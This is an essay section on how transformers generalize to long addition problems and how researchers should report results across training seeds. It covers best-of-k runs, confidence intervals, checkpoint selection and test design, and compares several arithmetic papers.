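Someone who adds two 100-digit numbers by hand will probably make a mistake, but that doesn't mean they can't add. Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, which is knowing the rules, from performance, which is applying them on a particular occasion. On this view, the models from the better FIRE runs have learned the algorithm but apply it imperfectly. Their errors look like slips, since more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

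Some models also improve with help that works for people. When Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each digit with its place value during multiplication, it became more accurate than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. Hou and colleagues split a long task about symbols from quantum mechanics into two parts, and the length at which Gemini 2.5 Pro got half its answers right rose from about 80 symbols to 136. Neither kind of help gives away the answer. But splitting a task would help just as much if the model's procedure only worked up to a certain length, so the improvement from splitting is weak evidence of competence.

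The comparison with people fails in several ways. A person who gets a sum wrong and repeats it will usually make a different mistake or none. The addition models always choose the most likely next token, so apart from floating-point rounding effects they give the same wrong answer every time. Their errors are part of the function they compute, which strictly speaking is not addition.

We also have separate evidence that people know the rule, because they can explain it, check their work and correct it. Their mistakes come largely from limits of memory and concentration, which pencil and paper relieve. A transformer's context already contains the whole problem and the answer so far. Its weights also both encode the procedure and determine how precisely attention locates each digit, so there is no obvious boundary between competence and performance.

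Without some restriction, one could use the distinction to excuse any result, including 0% accuracy at 100 digits. One reasonable restriction is to count an error as a slip only if it depends on details that have nothing to do with the sum. Index hints make this easy to test. An 80-digit sum needs 81 hints, including padding, and the model in Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) has an ordered set of 102, so the hints can start in 22 places. Swapping the two operands doubles this to 44 versions of the same sum.

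If a model gets 20% of 80-digit sums wrong because of errors that are independent across versions, a majority vote over nine versions would cut its error rate to about 2%. If it has a wrong rule for certain carries, or a procedure that doesn't work for 80 digits, the same sums should fail in nearly every version and voting would hardly help.

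## How should length generalization results be reported?

Suppose ten runs of one training recipe produce three models that add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly and seven that nearly always fail. The best run has an accuracy near 100%, the mean is about 30%, and the median is close to zero. Some published studies of arithmetic report the best run, while others report the mean or the median, so readers often can't compare their headline results directly.

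### Current practice in eight papers

The first seven papers in this table cover arithmetic, and the last covers regular languages:

| Paper | Runs per setting | Main result | Checkpoint rule | Metric | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) | 5 or 10 | Best run | None given | Exact match | 1,000 random sums per length |
| McLeish and colleagues | 3, sometimes 5 | Mean | 24 hours of training | Exact match | 100 sums per pair of lengths |
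| *Position Coupling* | 8 | Median with 95% interval | Lowest loss on 200-digit sums | Exact match | Sums of up to 200 digits |
| Cho and colleagues | 4 to 8 | Median | None given | Exact match, including written steps | 1,000 per combination of sizes |
| Cai and colleagues | 5 | Every run, best in bold | None given | Exact match | 1,024 fixed problems |
| *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* | 200 or 250 | Histogram, mean, success rate | At most 30,000 steps | Exact match and worst-token loss | 64,000 at one length |
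| Shintani | 5 or 10 | Mean and seed-by-seed comparison | None given | Exact match and partial scores | 1,000 per type of sum |
| Yang, Veseli and colleagues | 5 successes from up to 1,000 tries | Best run | First perfect score on short strings | Accuracy | 1,000 strings per length range |

Researchers who don't say how they chose a checkpoint presumably tested the model at the end of training. The metric varies less across papers than anything else does.

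The main figure in Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) compares the paper's extension ratio of 2.5 with ratios of 1.0 to 1.5 from four earlier papers. The 2.5 result is the best of ten runs, as is the result from Hattie Zhou et al. (2023). The other three results are copied from the original papers, which used different models, training lengths and numbers of runs. Readers therefore can't tell from the figure how much of the gap comes from the new recipe and how much from picking the best of ten runs.

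The choice of statistic can change the conclusion drawn from a single paper's results. *Position Coupling* reports medians, and by that measure six-layer models did slightly worse on long sums than shallower ones. But the best six-layer runs were nearly perfect up to 200 digits, so a graph of only the best runs would not have shown that the deeper models did worse.

McLeish and colleagues chose the mean over a best-of-ten score because their training gave fairly consistent results. They note that if one of three models failed, the mean would drop a lot.

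Other areas of machine learning have the same problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm with ten seeds and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages were so far apart that they looked like results from different algorithms. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which cites the 2018 paper, also examines reproducibility.

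### How much can a few runs show?

If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the best of k runs is a success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

| True success rate | Best of 3 | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% |
| 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

A best-of-ten graph therefore looks about the same whether a recipe works on 20% of seeds or on nearly all of them. Reporting the best seed also makes a recipe look better when researchers try more seeds, so comparing a best of ten with a best of three favors the first even if the recipes are equally good.

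Counting the successes is more informative, but the count should be reported with an interval. The standard exact method, due to Clopper and Pearson, gives the lowest and highest success rates that are reasonably compatible with the data. For three successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time.

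| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% |
| 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

So five failures in a row don't show that a recipe rarely works. If only the upper limit matters, putting the whole 5% error probability on that side lowers the limit for no successes in five runs from 52% to 45%. Both versions are legitimate, but a paper should state which one it uses.

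Comparing two recipes takes more runs than most people would expect. Suppose one succeeds in three of ten runs and the other in seven of ten. If the recipes were equally good, and the ten successes and ten failures were divided between them at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time. If the recipes had two and eight successes instead, the probability would be about 2%.

A mean with a standard deviation summarizes results well when most runs score near the mean, but poorly when the scores form two clusters. If three runs score 98% and seven score 2%, the mean is 31% and the standard deviation is 46 points. This suggests a typical range from −15% to 77%, although accuracy can't be negative and no run scored near 31%. The mean would also be the same for a training recipe whose models all solve 31% of long sums. The difference matters in practice because with the first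 recipe one can train several models and keep a good one.

Medians can hide failed runs. The median of eight runs is the average of the fourth and fifth best, so it can be close to 100% even if three runs score zero. Five successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 24% to 91%. The 95% intervals in *Position Coupling* help reveal hidden failures, because a group of failed runs would tend to widen them.

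*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends showing intervals and whole distributions of scores, which suits arithmetic well. It also recommends the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores. This second recommendation needs adapting, because if two runs in ten succeed, the interquartile mean excludes both.

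### What should a paper include?

A good summary of an addition experiment could be quite short. Here is one with invented numbers:

*We trained 20 models on sums of up to 40 digits, each with its own weight seed and data seed. After 50,000 steps, 9 of the 20 (45%, 95% interval 23% to 68%) solved at least 95% of random 100-digit sums. Six of those nine also solved at least 95% of 100-digit sums with a carry through every column.*

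The summary should give the success rate and come with a graph that has one curve per run, like the one in Cai and colleagues. The threshold for success is partly arbitrary. Zhao and colleagues used 20% accuracy for addition, while Price and colleagues used 99% for the Neural GPU. The threshold hardly matters if the runs form two clear clusters, and the graph shows whether they do. Researchers should still choose the threshold before they see the results, so that they can't pick one that makes their method look better.

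Publishing each run's accuracy also lets other people apply a different threshold or run a dip test. They can even convert the results to match a paper that gives only best runs. If s of n runs succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them includes a success is

1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in ten, a best-of-five graph would include a success 92% of the time.

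**Accuracy at every length.** An extension ratio depends on the accuracy threshold, the statistic and the longest test. *Position Coupling* counts a length as solved if the median accuracy of its runs is above 95%. These are its results for one-layer models:

| Training length | Longest length solved | Extension ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 135 | 6.75 |
| 30 | 200 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 200 | 5.0 |

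The ratio seems to fall as the training length grows, but the last two results are at the limit of the test. The models had no position numbers for sums longer than 200 digits, so the true ratios could be higher. Readers can see this limit when a curve is still near 100% at the end of the graph, but they could mistake a ratio of 5.0 for a finding about the model.

Averaging accuracy over lengths can hide failure at some of them. McLeish and colleagues report average accuracy over all combinations of lengths up to 100 digits that fall outside the training range of 20 digits. A model that failed only when both numbers had more than 90 digits would still average about 99%. McLeish and colleagues also print the full grid of results, which would show such a failure. For nested expressions, a grid should separate length, depth and the number of arguments.

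**Exact match and per-digit accuracy.** Exact match measures how often a model gets the whole answer right, but it treats an answer with one wrong digit the same as an answer with a hundred. Per-digit accuracy distinguishes these cases. Comparing the two metrics shows whether errors are spread across answers, as the formula q^n assumes, or concentrated in a few.

Reports should describe the metric precisely. Shintani measures token accuracy by giving the model the correct earlier characters before each prediction, so one mistake can't cause the next. A score based on the model's own output could be much lower. Cho and colleagues apply exact match to the written steps as well as the final answer. For 30 numbers of 30 digits, a model must get 1,023 consecutive tokens right, so 90% accuracy on this test means an error rate of about one token in 10,000. In their parity experiment, they score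 only the final answer.

**Separate seeds for weights and data.** *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) recommends varying as many sources of randomness as possible. This works best for estimating a success rate, because someone who repeats the experiment will usually get new weights and data. Cai and colleagues kept the data fixed, so their five runs can't show whether a different sample would have given similar results.

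A grid of weight seeds and data seeds makes it easier to find the cause of the variation, but its runs are not fully independent. The eight runs in *Position Coupling* combine two data seeds with four seeds for the weights and training. If success depended mostly on the data, we would learn little more from these eight runs than from two independent ones. Readers can check this when the two kinds of seed are recorded separately.

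**Researchers should choose checkpoints by a rule that ignores accuracy on long sums.** That accuracy can swing a lot during training, so picking the checkpoint where it is highest is another kind of best-of-k. Suppose a run exceeds 95% accuracy at 100 digits at only one checkpoint in ten. Researchers who save 20 checkpoints and keep the best will get one above 95% in 88% of runs. This assumes that checkpoints are independent, which neighboring ones probably aren't, so the real effect is likely to be smaller.

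*Position Coupling* selects the checkpoint with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, the longest in its tests. Its results therefore show that the model can add such numbers at some point in training, but not necessarily at the end. The simplest fair rule is to fix the number of training steps in advance, then either test the final model or average results over a fixed set of late checkpoints.

The same rule should apply to other settings. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) compared learning rates and dropout levels by accuracy on 100-digit sums, the same length as in their main result. Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose from at least 54 combinations of settings per language in a similar way, but then trained new seeds with the best one. This removes part of the advantage gained from choosing this way, because a combination that did well by luck has to do well again.

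**Random sums and sums with long carries.** Random sums contain so few long carry chains that a model can get nearly all of them right with a wrong carry rule. Shintani shows a related problem with random test sets. He built a simple lookup table that records what happens in training for each pair of digits and incoming carry, and used it to reconstruct answers to two-digit sums that were not in the training data. These are its scores on different kinds of test sums, with and without the knowledge that a + b equals b + a:

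| Sums kept out of training | Table alone | With a + b = b + a |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Certain pairs of units digits | 0% | 85% |
| Certain tens digits with a carry | 0% | 70% |
| Sums with sustained carries | 0% | 0% |

All the random test sums were new, but the table solved every one because the training sums already contained all the pieces. Each of the other tests requires something different that is missing from the training data. For long addition, a useful test set would include carry chains of several fixed lengths, so that a paper can report accuracy by chain length as well as by number length.

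The number of training runs matters more than the number of test problems. At 90% accuracy, testing a model on 100 sums gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, and testing it on 1,000 gives about two. More sums would measure that one model more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much accuracy varies between runs.

A fair comparison gives every method the same number of seeds and a similar amount of tuning. Results copied from earlier papers rarely meet this condition, but reproducing an old method also has pitfalls. *Position Coupling* reimplemented index hints because the original code was unavailable, and the resulting models, trained on up to 30 digits, did not generalize beyond 50. However, these models combined the hints with an absolute position encoding or no position encoding, not with FIRE and randomized positions.

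McLeish and colleagues tested index hints with randomized FIRE, and they acknowledge that a better seed might have improved the result. This is a concern with three runs, because a baseline that succeeds on 20% of seeds will fail in all three about half the time.

Small details of the code may matter too. McLeish and colleagues' model multiplied with nearly perfect accuracy within the training range without writing out intermediate steps, while Cho and colleagues' model failed completely in a similar experiment. Cho and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how each team programmed the attention layers, but they did not test this. When a reproduction does worse than the original, a paper should report both accuracies.

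### What does the best run prove?

Best-of-k results can legitimately be used to refute the claim that transformers can't learn to add numbers longer than those in training. A single good run is enough, because it shows that the network can represent a solution that works at the tested lengths and that ordinary training can find it. For example, one model that solves 98% of 1,000 random 100-digit sums refutes the claim, since nobody could get that score by guessing. Yongchao Zhou et al. (2024) use their result this way when they conclude that nothing inherent in the transformer's design prevents length generalization.

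The best run also matters to anyone who needs just one working model. Long sums are easy to generate and check, so a user can train ten models and keep the best. If 20% of runs succeed, it takes five runs on average to get a working model. Another reason to publish the success rate is that it lets readers estimate how much compute they will need, including for failed runs.

The wording should match the evidence:

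| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Best of 10 runs succeeds | This recipe can produce a model that adds 100-digit numbers |
| 9 of 20 runs succeed | This recipe works in roughly a quarter to two-thirds of runs |
| 29 of 29 runs succeed | This recipe fails in fewer than 10% of runs |

The best result from ten runs doesn't support the statement that "transformers trained on 40 digits generalize to 100", because most readers will take that statement to describe a typical run. It's also weak evidence that one position encoding is better than another, unless the other runs show the same difference.

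Two precautions make a best-of-k result more trustworthy. One is to retest the selected model on new sums, because its first score was used to select it. The other is to state whether the curve follows a single run or takes the highest accuracy across runs at each length. If different runs are best at 60 and 100 digits, the second kind of curve doesn't show the accuracy of any single model.

### Paying for more runs

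For small arithmetic models, compute time is not a strong argument against using more seeds. An addition model in McLeish and colleagues took 24 hours to train on one inexpensive graphics card. Testing it took almost 66 hours on a different card, because the main grid alone has 10,000 combinations of lengths with 100 sums each. Testing ten lengths with 1,000 sums each would require only 1% as many problems, and the time saved could be used for at least two more training runs. The published results took about 28,000 hours in total, enough to train nearly 1,200 addition models.

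Multiplication is a harder case because each of their models took 192 hours to train and less than one hour to test. Even so, researchers can usually train fewer variants and give the important ones more seeds. With a budget of 60 runs, for example, 20 runs each for three recipes would support firmer conclusions than five runs each for twelve. Exploratory variants can have a single run if the paper clearly labels them as exploratory.

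Repeating training runs can be impractical for large language models, because a single run can use most of a laboratory's budget. One successful run shows that success is possible but is almost no evidence of reliability, since the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends down to 2.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that the success rate changes with model size, so extrapolating from small models is risky.

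Zhao and colleagues retrained 80 copies of a pretrained model with new random last layers, which takes far less compute than 80 full runs. But all the copies inherit most of their weights from the same original model, so this method can't measure how much the results would vary if the original training had used a different seed.
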